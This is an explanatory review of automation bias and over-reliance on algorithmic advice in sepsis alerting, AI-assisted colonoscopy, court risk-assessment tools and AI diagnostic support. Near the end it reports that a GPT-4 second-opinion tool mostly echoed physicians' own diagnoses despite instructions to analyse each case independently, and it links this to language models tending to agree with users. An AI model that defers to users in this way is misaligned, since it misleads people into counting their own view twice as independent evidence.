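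The alert burden can grow even if nobody changes the software. Michigan switched its sepsis alerts off in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, because nurses said they were getting too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9 to 21 per cent. Total alerts rose by 43 per cent, even though the hospitals had 35 per cent fewer patients.

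Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, since hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. The study did not measure the alerts' accuracy or how often nurses ignored them, but it supports the nurses' complaint about volume. Even an accurate alert is of little use if nobody has time to respond. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026) warn in their review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, that frequent false alarms erode trust and make clinicians less responsive.

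The same system can also cause over-reliance when it gives no alert. At Michigan, about 7 per cent of all hospital stays involved sepsis, compared with 5 per cent of those without an alert. The absence of an alert was therefore only weak evidence that a patient did not have sepsis. A doctor could ignore most alerts and still worry less about a patient who had none.

Staff responses are hard to study from records. A different system, TREWS, alerted clinicians at five hospitals and asked them to confirm whether the patient might have sepsis. According to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours. But the study did not randomise response times, and clinicians may have confirmed alerts fastest on well-staffed wards, where patients would have done better anyway.

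### The revised sepsis model

Epic released a second version in 2022. Each hospital can train it on its own past patients, and it uses a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. To make the systems comparable, the researchers set the model's threshold in each to catch 60 per cent of the sepsis cases analysed.

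| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out because they began before the model could give a reliable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7 to 14 per cent of those it flagged had sepsis. But a hospital could not safely copy another's settings. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its cases.

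The cases in the last row met the criteria for sepsis within an hour, before a basic blood count was available. Counting them as missed lowers the share of all sepsis cases that the model caught at Michigan from 60 per cent to about 42. Some of those patients may have been so obviously ill that they needed no alert. The number of alerts also remained high. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 of them to catch one case of sepsis that would begin within the next 12 hours.

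The new definition still depends partly on what doctors do, because it counts a patient as having a suspected infection only if someone orders a culture and gives antibiotics. Suppose an alert prompts a doctor to do both for a patient with failing kidneys but no infection. The patient may then count as a sepsis case, which makes the false alarm look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's accuracy. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new version arrived, which is somewhat reassuring. But the hospitals had already been using the old version, so alerts could have affected the earlier records too.

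A hospital can avoid this problem by running the model without showing anyone the scores. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, did so for 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. The AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three definitions of sepsis, and was 0.89 with the definition that Epic used for training. At one threshold the model caught 82 per cent of cases under that definition, but staff would have had to check nearly nine flagged patients to find each one.

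Two-thirds of those visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department. Few of these patients had sepsis, and a model can easily give a low score to someone with a sprained ankle. The AUC was only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, who are generally sicker and so harder to tell apart. It also fell to 0.75 when the researchers left out scores calculated after a doctor had ordered a lactate test, which is often used when sepsis is suspected. Leaving out scores calculated after orders for cultures or antibiotics made no such difference.

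These studies show that the revised model predicts sepsis better, but not that it saves lives, because Wong and colleagues did not test its effect on deaths and Dutta and colleagues kept its scores hidden.

### Colonoscopy after the program is switched off

Doctors who use a program for years may also lose some of their ability to work without it. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a survey of American health workers in which 77 per cent of physicians and 70 per cent of nurses said they worried about this. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI programs draw a box around suspicious growths on the screen.

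Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a program at the end of 2021. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the program arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations. In the next three months they used it for some examinations but not others, and their detection rate without it was 22.4 per cent. The comparison covers 1,443 unaided examinations. Sánchez reports a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

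But the study compared one season with the next and had no control group, so the patients may have changed. Rosenbluth also reports, in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, that doctors performed about twice as many colonoscopies after the program arrived, so they may have paid less attention to each one. To separate these explanations, researchers would need similar centres that did not introduce AI. If detection fell there too, the program would probably not be the cause.

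The examinations done with AI make the result harder to interpret. According to a press release republished by Digitpatrox, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of them. That is lower than the 28.4 per cent they had found unaided a few months earlier, although large trials have found that AI raises detection. The doctors' skills may have declined so much that AI could not make up for it, or a change in the patients or workload may have lowered detection both with and without AI. The difference is also small enough to be due to chance.

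Budzyń and his co-author Marcin Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News, in an article republished by The Hospitalist, that the fall pointed to "a genuine change in behavior". But according to Centrum.cz's *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí*, Romańczyk has also said that the team could not tell whether doctors noticed less without AI or examined patients differently. A doctor who has started to move the camera faster may only need a reminder to slow down, but one who no longer recognises a flat adenoma may need retraining. The team did not test whether the fall was reversible.

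*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian study, looked for the same loss of skill in doctors with different levels of experience. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies and found no significant change in their unaided performance, according to the Hungarian news site Life.hu. This weakens the case that a loss of skill is inevitable, but does not rule out a loss, because 13 doctors may not be typical and a modest decline can fail to reach statistical significance.

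AI might help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI later scored better on quality measures. But the study included only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for much of the difference.

Robert Wachter, a physician quoted by Rosenbluth, asks whether losing a skill matters, since new tools have made many old skills obsolete. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist, replies that people must supervise AI over the long term because its performance can change as the world changes. A doctor who can no longer spot an adenoma without a box around it will not notice when the program misses one, so her *w* falls in the formula for a doctor working with a model.

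Suppose a doctor is right 80 per cent of the time alone. When she uses a program, she accepts 96 per cent of its correct answers and catches 30 per cent of its mistakes. After several years, she is right only 74 per cent of the time alone and catches only 20 per cent of the program's mistakes. The program's accuracy then drops to 73 per cent, perhaps because the hospital has bought a new camera. With her old skills, she would have been right 78 per cent of the time with the program and 80 per cent without it, so it would have been better to switch it off. With her present skills, she is right about 75 per cent of the time with it and 74 per cent without it, so the program seems to help.

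Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, raises a similar concern that earlier trials of AI in colonoscopy would have overstated its benefit if regular use had already made the doctors worse at unaided examinations. In the Polish figures, AI looks about three points better than unaided examinations from the same months, but about three points worse than those from before AI was introduced.

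## Risk assessment tools observed in everyday use

Courts often keep both the tool's recommendation and the judge's decision, so researchers can count how often the two differ, whereas hospital records rarely show whether a doctor agreed with a program's advice. In Kentucky and Virginia, the most closely studied states, judges rejected recommendations for leniency more often than they followed them.

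Because nobody assigned these tools at random, researchers have studied their effects using the date of a law change, a cut-off between nearly identical defendants and, in one county, a computer fault.

### Kentucky's default of release

Kentucky has had some form of pretrial risk score since the 1970s, but judges consulted it inconsistently. After a decade in which the state's jails and prisons filled up, the legislature passed House Bill 463, which took effect in June 2011. The law required judges to consider the score when they set bail and made release without money bail the default for anyone rated low or moderate risk. A judge could depart from the default by giving a reason, and it was enough to say "flight risk" to a court officer over the phone.

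Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the default. It actually rose by four points, from 63 to 67 per cent. (Stevenson's single-authored 2018 article gives the same two percentages for all defendants, including those at high risk.) Within a couple of years, the release rate was lower than before the reform.

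Judges changed their bail decisions more than these figures suggest. The Intercept (2020) reports, citing Stevenson's research, that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months. Many of them would probably have found the money and been released anyway, which would explain why the overall release rate rose by much less. But here too judges moved back toward their earlier practice, and by the beginning of 2016 more than half of the initial increase had disappeared.

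This looks like under-reliance, but, as in Utah, judges may have disagreed with the rule rather than the score. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) found that about 90 per cent of cases qualified for the legislature's default, although judges had previously granted release without money bail in only 32 per cent. To match earlier practice, the default would have had to cover scores below 4 on the state's 24-point scale, instead of below 14. Stevenson also found that missed court dates and pretrial crime rose after the reform, so the extra releases did some harm, and judges may have given that harm more weight than legislators did.

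Judges also varied widely in how often they granted release without money bail. The median judge granted it to 37 per cent of low- and moderate-risk defendants, while some granted it to more than 70 per cent and others to almost nobody. Stevenson and Doleac point to elections as one source of harshness, because voters may punish a judge for a crime committed by someone she released. In New Jersey, where governors who favoured reform appointed the judges, the jail population fell sharply after the state adopted a risk tool. But the state overhauled its bail system at the same time, so it is hard to say how much the tool or the appointments contributed.

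### Being told what to do

The Kentucky law let Albright separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the information behind it. From March 2011 to mid-2013, court officers calculated risk with the same checklist. They interviewed each defendant, added up points for things such as missed court dates and pending cases, and phoned a judge, who usually decided within minutes. The officers told the judge only the risk level, which was low for up to 5 points, moderate for 6 to 13 and high for 14 or more.

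From June 2011, low- and moderate-risk cases came with a recommendation to release without money bail, while high-risk cases still came with no recommendation. The risk calculation stayed the same, and judges could already hear the risk level before the change. If recommendations matter only as information about risk, judges' decisions should not have changed.

Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, release without money bail started at 31 per cent and rose by 15 percentage points relative to the trend among high-risk defendants. The increase appeared at every risk score from 0 to 13.

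Albright then compared defendants just below and just above the boundaries between risk levels. The table shows how much more often judges granted release without money bail to those just below each boundary.

| Boundary | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate and high risk (recommendation begins here after the law) | 6.1 points | 13.7 points | 7.6 points |
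| Low and moderate risk (same recommendation on both sides) | 6.7 points | 8.3 points | 1.6 points |

Even before the law, judges were more lenient with defendants just below the upper boundary, partly because "moderate" sounds better than "high" and partly because fewer of those defendants had earlier felony convictions. Subtracting that earlier gap from the gap after the law removes both influences and leaves an effect of 7.6 percentage points from the recommendation. Judges granted release without money bail to only 16 per cent of defendants who scored 14, so the recommendation increased such releases by almost half in borderline cases.

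One objection to this result is that some judges may have ignored the scores until the law required their use, and so received new information along with the recommendation. In that case, the gap between low and moderate risk should also have widened. It widened by only 1.6 points, which could easily be chance. Taken at face value, this change implies that judges were already considering the risk level in about 81 per cent of cases (6.7 / 8.3), and it reduces the estimated effect of the recommendation from 7.6 points to 6.2.

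Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects judges from blame. It fits easily into McLaughlin and Spiess's model, where a judge who faced no extra blame released people whose risk was below 25 per cent. Suppose she can now tell reporters that she followed the legislature's rule, and this reduces the cost to her of a crime by someone she released from 3 to 2, while a needless jailing still costs 1. Her cut-off rises to

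1 / (1 + 2) = 33 per cent,

so she releases more people without having learned anything new about them.

Other explanations would also fit these figures. Judges had to give a reason for refusing the recommendation, and a judge with a long list of calls may have complied to save time. Some may also have felt a duty to do what the legislature asked. Unlike automation bias, neither explanation requires a judge to overestimate the checklist. Albright had less than three months of data from before the law, and the study stops in June 2013, so it can't show whether the recommendation kept its influence as release rates declined.

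### One recommendation and a wider racial gap

Before the law took effect, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores had about the same chance of avoiding money bail. Afterwards, white defendants were ten percentage points more likely to avoid it. Albright estimates that the recommendation raised leniency by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants.

Black defendants had somewhat higher scores on average, so judges would have produced a gap of 3.3 points across all cases even if they had followed every recommendation, but the actual gap was 9.3 points.

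Most of the difference arose because some judges responded to the recommendation more than others. When Albright allowed for each judge's response, the extra benefit to white defendants shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Black people make up less than 5 per cent of defendants in over half of Kentucky's counties and more than 30 per cent in a few others, where judges tended to change their habits less.

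Suppose one judge sees 95 white and 5 Black defendants and becomes 20 points more lenient towards all of them. Another sees 60 white and 40 Black defendants and becomes 5 points more lenient towards all of them. Each judge treats the two groups identically, so an audit of either one would find nothing wrong, but across both courts leniency rises by about 14 points for white defendants and 7 for Black defendants.

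The Kentucky figures are weak evidence of selective adherence, but better evidence that optional advice can increase inequality when the people free to ignore it work in different places. It is unclear why judges with more Black defendants responded less. They may have thought the recommendation gave them less protection from political criticism, differed in experience, or faced more competitive elections.

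### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia had lengthened sentences for violent crime and was worried about overcrowding, so its legislature asked the sentencing commission to identify the lowest-risk 25 per cent of nonviolent offenders. From 2002, courts across the state scored people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences for whom the sentencing guidelines would otherwise recommend jail or prison. If the score was low enough, the guidelines recommended diversion, usually to probation or another community sentence, or to jail instead of prison.

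Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, tested whether judges heeded the tool's recommendations by comparing offenders just below the cut-off for recommending diversion with offenders just above it. Because a one-point difference in score means little, the two groups should be almost the same apart from the recommendation. Those who barely qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter.

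Yet incarceration did not fall after the tool was introduced. Among offenders eligible for scoring, the diversion rate went from 34 to 33 per cent and the incarceration rate from 81 to 82 per cent.

These findings are compatible, because the comparison at the cut-off measures only the difference between two groups. Suppose judges used to incarcerate 80 per cent of offenders on both sides of the cut-off. If they now incarcerate 77 per cent of those just below it and 83 per cent of those just above it, the gap is six points but the total hasn't changed. Stevenson and Doleac found something similar across the range of scores: low-risk offenders received shorter sentences and high-risk offenders longer ones. Judges were also more likely to override lenient recommendations, rejecting 57 per cent of recommendations to divert someone but only 27 per cent of recommendations against diversion.

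Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that moving prison time from low-risk to high-risk people reduced crime, though it should do so even if total prison time stays the same. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time. Incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing, which is evidence against the possible explanation that prison makes high-risk people more likely to offend later.

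Another possibility is that nobody can predict reoffending very well. The best predictions the researchers could build explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in who reoffended. That is low, but predictions that explain little of the variation might still be useful to a court. If half of all offenders had a 20 per cent chance of reoffending and the other half had a 30 per cent chance, knowing which half someone belonged to would explain only about 1.3 per cent of the variation. Knowing this would help a court less if judges could already tell the two groups apart by reading the file, and Stevenson and Doleac could not determine how much the score added to what judges knew.

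The clearest reason is that judges did not want to lock up young people. Young offenders got high risk scores because age is among the best predictors of crime, but judges have long been more lenient with them because they consider young people less to blame. Use of the tool raised young defendants' probability of incarceration by 4 percentage points and their sentence length by 12 per cent, both relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, these increases were 15 percentage points and 53 per cent.

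Judges therefore blocked most of the increase that the tool recommended. If the only goal is to predict crime, these overrides were errors, and a study that scored judges on rearrests would count them as errors. But a judge who thinks that a 19-year-old deserves a second chance has not misjudged his risk. She is considering blame, which the score did not measure, as in Loomis.

In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) again found no detectable improvement in public safety or reduction in incarceration. When they simulated strict compliance with the tool, incarceration fell overall but young people received longer sentences. Whether Virginia's judges used the tool badly depends on how one weighs these two simulated effects against each other.

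The 2019 version found no effect on racial disparities across the state, although it could not rule out a moderate increase in sentences for Black defendants relative to white ones. Disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the tool. Black defendants had higher scores, and judges were also more likely to be lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. This difference in leniency looks more like selective adherence than anything seen in Kentucky, though judges may have been reacting to case facts that the score left out.

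Virginia used a separate tool for sex offenders, intended to lengthen sentences for those at high risk, but sentences for sex offenders as a whole went down. A high score raised the top of the recommended range, while a low score changed nothing. Offenders just above the cut-off got sentences about 34 per cent longer than those just below it. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score gave judges political protection for leniency they already favoured. Many judges had told them in interviews that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. There were relatively few sex offenders to study, so this is an interpretation, but it resembles Albright's account of bail in Kentucky.

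### How many judges improve on the algorithm

A judge may override a tool because she notices something the tool doesn't account for, because she wants a different balance between liberty and safety, or because she has made a mistake. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tried to separate judges' skill from their preferences in a large mid-Atlantic city with a long-established pretrial risk tool. They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that leniency alone would not affect the comparison.

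Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, and 16 of the 80 miss court or get arrested again. The alternative is to release the 80 with the lowest algorithmic risk scores. If only 14 of those would miss court or get arrested again, the judge's overrides have done harm. If 18 would, the judge is using relevant information that the algorithm lacks.

The selective labels problem arises here too, because the algorithm's 80 include some people whom the judge jailed. Angelova and colleagues got round it by comparing judges, whom the court assigned to cases more or less at random. Their method looks at everyone whose score is low enough to be among the algorithm's 80. If judges who release 80 per cent of this group see 15.5 per cent of those they release misbehave, and judges who release 90 per cent see 16.5 per cent, the trend suggests that a judge who released the whole group would see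 about 17.5 per cent, or 14 people out of 80. The researchers repeated this calculation at many cut-offs to match different judges' release rates.

Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent of the usual rate. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of judges would have had less misconduct if they had chosen their overrides at random.

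The good judges were hard to identify. They overrode the algorithm about as often as other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They had similar experience and politics, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The better judges differed from the weaker ones in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to factors such as an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also overreacted after hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, jailing more low-risk people in other cases with no measurable gain in safety. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race when setting money bail, while the better ones gave more importance to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford.

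Stevenson and Doleac, drawing on their work in Virginia, argue that judges probably dislike jailing young people before trial too, so researchers may mistake mercy for poor prediction. However, bail is a better test of prediction than sentencing because the law in this city told judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues also got similar results for defendants of different ages, and mercy towards the young can't explain why overrides were unsuccessful among older defendants. The results were also similar across races and levels of education, and when they counted only missed court dates or only new crimes.

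The estimates still depend on extending a trend to defendants whom few judges released, and they describe a single city. They also seem to conflict with the Dane County trial, in which the judge made fewer mistakes than the Public Safety Assessment would have made alone. But that trial followed one judge, who may have been unusually good. It also compared the judge with recommendations that called for cash bail more often, and counted each needless demand for bail as a mistake. Angelova and colleagues removed that difference by holding the release rate fixed, which matters because an algorithm can rank defendants better than a judge does and still have a badly chosen cut-off.

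### Wrong scores and racial disparity in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016 they have seen a risk score much like the one in the Colorado trial. At the highest scores, investigation is the default, and screeners need a supervisor's approval to override it.

For a time, a software fault gave some families the wrong score. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later recalculated the scores and compared how screeners had responded to correct and incorrect ones. They reported in 2020 that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The study resembles an experiment with planted errors, but these errors were accidental and affected real families.

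This doesn't show that the screeners noticed the fault. A screener who never looked at the score would also agree with correct scores more often than with incorrect ones, because her judgment and a correct score would both be based on the same family history. De-Arteaga and colleagues partly addressed this problem by showing that screeners' decisions changed after the tool was introduced, so they were not ignoring it altogether. The best reading is that the score influenced them without replacing their own assessment.

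Unlike many users of such tools, the screeners had also heard the allegation and could look up much of the history that the software had got wrong. If the model had erred more subtly, for instance by giving too much weight to a parent's old drug charge, the records would have looked normal and the screeners would have had less evidence of the error.

In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues studied racial disparity in the same office, using four years of decisions and interviews with screeners. They estimated that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent disparity between the rates at which the county investigated Black and white children. When screeners made the decisions, the disparity was 9 per cent. Screeners said they looked at the whole situation and made allowances for information unavailable to the algorithm.

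That comparison used a hypothetical policy, since the county never let the algorithm decide alone. It also can't show whether the tool widened or narrowed disparities, which would require a comparison with screeners who had no score. The Colorado trial had such a group, and there the score seems to have reduced investigations of low-risk Black children. A smaller disparity also doesn't necessarily mean more accurate decisions. Screeners may have spared Black families needless investigations, missed Black children in danger, or both. To find out, researchers would need to know what happened to the children the county did not visit.

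### How court staff describe their use of scores

Records show when a judge departed from a risk score, but not why. Sociologist Sino Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four American criminal courts for a study published in 2024. He found that they used algorithms selectively, rather than resisting them as he had expected. They used scores to get through minor cases quickly and to justify sanctions. They tended to discount a low score when it clashed with their own view of a serious charge, such as domestic violence.

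Laboratory studies of confirmation bias would predict this behaviour, but a judge may have good reasons for it. For example, a general score for rearrest may be a poor guide to the danger facing a particular victim. Interviews can't show how often judges discount only the scores they dislike, because people are not always aware of what influenced them and may prefer to describe themselves as independent.

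In 2023 Dasha Pruss reported on interviews with 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania, where a new sentencing tool had taken years to develop. Judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool, and some called it useless. Pruss attributes this mainly to organisational factors and less to distrust of algorithms. Local courts had different customs about presentence reports, the sentencing commission had weakened the tool after public opposition, and judges were poorly informed about it.

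Other people can influence the score before it reaches a judge. In fieldwork at a police department and a criminal court, Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin (2021) found that some staff resisted predictive tools by ignoring them or by obscuring or adjusting the data they supplied. They argue that such tools move discretion to less visible parts of an organisation. For example, a pretrial officer who thinks a defendant deserves a chance might accept a cousin's word as verification of his address. In Kentucky, a small change like this could have moved a defendant from high risk, which carried no recommendation, to moderate risk, which carried a recommendation of release.

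The judge on the phone would hear only "moderate". She might take the score as independent support for the officer's favourable account of the defendant, when the officer had influenced both. A researcher would then record that the judge followed the algorithm, although the officer's opinion had decided the outcome. Officers who move defendants across a boundary between risk levels can also distort the comparisons used in Kentucky and Virginia, which assume that defendants on either side are alike. Officers have less room to do this with criminal records, which supply most of the points, than with an address.

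### Why blind acceptance is harder to find

In these courts and agencies, researchers have much stronger evidence of overrides and selective use than of blind acceptance. The difference partly reflects how people behave. Judges are used to deciding for themselves, and a law that lets them reject advice by saying two words over the phone does little to change that.

But overrides are also easier to detect. Anyone with the records can count them, but the records don't distinguish a judge who accepts a wrong score without thinking from one who considers the case carefully and agrees. In Allegheny County, researchers could identify the wrong scores only because a fault had produced errors they could find by recalculating. In most courts nobody knows which scores are wrong, so the omission and commission errors that Skitka counted would go undetected.

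Compliance can also be much higher among officials with less independence. Officers at Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the American agency that detains immigrants, almost never released someone when their risk tool recommended detention. They may have trusted the tool, agreed with its recommendation, or followed it because they believed their superiors expected them to, even if they thought it was wrong.

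## Tests of ways to reduce over-reliance

A remedy for over-reliance should help a doctor catch more of a program's mistakes without making her reject more of its correct answers. Many remedies do some of both. In the formula for a doctor working with a model, they raise *w*, her accuracy where the program is wrong, and lower *r*, her accuracy where it is right. If the program is right a share *a* of the time, a remedy improves her decisions overall only if

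(1 − *a*) × (rise in *w*) > *a* × (fall in *r*).

With a program that is right 90 per cent of the time, *w* has to rise by more than nine points for every point that *r* falls. Simply making people more suspicious of a good program will often fail this test. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment in which the treated participants followed an AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often, although they knew it was right 85 per cent of the time. The answers they gave instead were right only about 25 per cent of the time. If the researchers had shown them only wrong recommendations, the same behaviour would have looked like an improvement.

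### Explanations

Showing doctors why a program reached its answer can make a wrong answer more convincing, although in theory it should help them tell good answers from bad ones. Bokov and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Umerenkov and others in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. Visual explanations also did not protect the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment from a biased model.

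Suppose a program reports pneumonia and highlights a pale patch on the left lung. The explanation looks sound because the patch is there. But the highlighting only helps the doctor find the patch. She still has to decide whether it is pneumonia or an old scar, which is the hard part of reading the X-ray.

Explanations should help more when checking an answer is much easier than working it out. A sudoku may take twenty minutes to solve and one minute to check. If a program advises stopping a drug because of a kidney test and shows where the result appears in the patient's record, a nurse can confirm it in seconds.

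Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in 2023, in five experiments where 731 people worked with a simulated AI to solve mazes. How much people over-relied on the AI depended on the difficulty of the maze and of the explanation, and on the money at stake. Participants seemed to weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. Suppose a clerk's software gets one answer in twenty wrong, and each mistake takes an hour to fix. Checking every answer would save an average of three minutes per answer, so it is worth doing if a check takes two minutes but not if it takes ten. In a hospital, most of the harm from a mistake falls on the patient, so a busy doctor may check less often than her patients would want.

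The evidence on other kinds of explanation is mixed. Ziadeh and Knoche report that some researchers found that model cards, which describe a model's training data and known weaknesses, reduced automation bias, while others found no effect. Subject experts tend to care more about how a model works overall than about why it made a particular recommendation, because they can often judge the individual case from the raw data.

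### Judges and counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to a case that would change the model's output. In the Dane County example, the 22-year-old's recommendation would have changed from cash bail to a signature bond if the defendant had been 23. A judge who learned this might conclude that the recommendation was a close call.

Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, tried counterfactual explanations on eight sitting judges in two American states, all from districts that used the Public Safety Assessment. The researchers based the cases on real ones from an Iowa county but invented the defendants' names and other personal details. The judges thought aloud as they read each case and the tool's recommendation, and made a decision. They then saw which changes to a single risk factor would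 have changed the recommendation, and could revise their decision.

The explanations did not alter the judges' decisions. The judges first mistook the hypothetical changes for new facts about the defendant. Once they understood that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored them, because they saw their job as deciding about the actual defendant. Explicit coaching on how to use the explanations made no difference.

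Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training was the reason. Judges often ask whether a victim would have been hurt if the defendant had acted differently, but not what they would decide if the defendant had a different past. The judges' objection was reasonable, since the defendant was 22, not 23. But the explanation was meant to tell them about the tool, and hearing that the score was close to the cut-off might have been more useful. The study had only eight judges, who completed an average of 4.4 cases each, so it can't rule out a small effect. Still, the judges averaged 16 years on the bench, and their reactions were very consistent.

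### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach, called cognitive forcing, is to make people think before they can accept an answer. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three versions with 199 online participants, who chose ingredients to replace in a meal with the help of a simulated AI. Depending on the version, participants had to ask for the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or give their own answer first. They over-relied on the AI less than people who saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away.

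Participants gave the worst ratings to the versions that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more. If a hospital adopted one of these designs, staff might look for ways around it, and it might help less with staff who don't enjoy effortful thinking, even though they need it most.

Hospitals could most easily adopt the version in which doctors give their own answer first. It guards against automation bias because the doctor examines the evidence before the program can influence her, and any difference between their answers is obvious. But it may encourage confirmation bias. A doctor who has written down "pneumonia" may defend that diagnosis by looking for reasons to dismiss a different answer from the program, as the psychologists in Bashkirova and Krpan's experiment seemed to do.

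*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared showing physicians an AI's diagnoses before and after they gave their own. Seventy American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. The researchers assigned 27 of them to see the AI's diagnoses first. The other 43 first answered using conventional resources such as medical reference sites and Google, then gave their answers to the AI, read its response and decided whether to revise. In both groups, the AI could also summarise where it and the physician disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis.

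| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point advantage of seeing the AI first over deciding first could easily be due to chance (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). But physicians who saw the AI first did 8.9 per cent better on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts of the test that matter most to a patient.

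The 75 per cent comes from the first answers of the physicians who later got a second opinion, not from a separate group. Some of their improvement to 82 per cent might therefore have come from looking at the case again rather than from the AI.

The trial also can't show which order is safer when the AI is wrong, because the researchers did not plant any errors. The AI alone scored 12 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources, so following it more closely would tend to raise physicians' scores. When the AI gave a second opinion, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Physicians who saw the AI first had no earlier answers to compare, so the trial could not detect whether the AI led some of them to abandon a correct diagnosis.

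The better order could depend on how accurate the program is. In a made-up example, doctors who see the advice first accept 96 per cent of correct answers and catch 30 per cent of mistakes. Those who decide first stick to their own judgement more, so they accept 92 per cent of correct answers and catch 50 per cent of mistakes.

| Doctors' accuracy | Program right 90% of the time | Program right 70% of the time |
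|---|---|---|
| See the advice first | 89% | 76% |
| Decide first | 88% | 79% |

Seeing the program's advice before deciding is better than deciding first only if the program is right more than about 83 per cent of the time. A hospital that doesn't know how accurate a program is on its own patients has a reason to make doctors decide first.

Everett and colleagues also found that the physicians' answers influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when it gave a second opinion, compared with 3 per cent when it went first. The researchers had instructed it to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. Language models tend to agree with their users, partly because their training rewards responses that people like.

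A physician who asked the AI for a second opinion may therefore have received part of her own back. If she took the AI's agreement as independent support, she counted the same evidence twice. A hospital could avoid this by having the AI analyse the case before it receives her answer, and showing her the result only after she has committed to an answer.

Deciding first also takes longer. Second-opinion cases took an average of 57 seconds more, though that difference could be due to chance. The difference was 92 seconds after the researchers excluded six physicians, all in the second-opinion group, who had not followed the instructions. Some had pasted in the case without their own answers. For a doctor who sees twenty patients a day, the extra time would add up to between 19 and 31 minutes. If 6 of 43 physicians skipped steps in a supervised session, more might do so on a busy ward.

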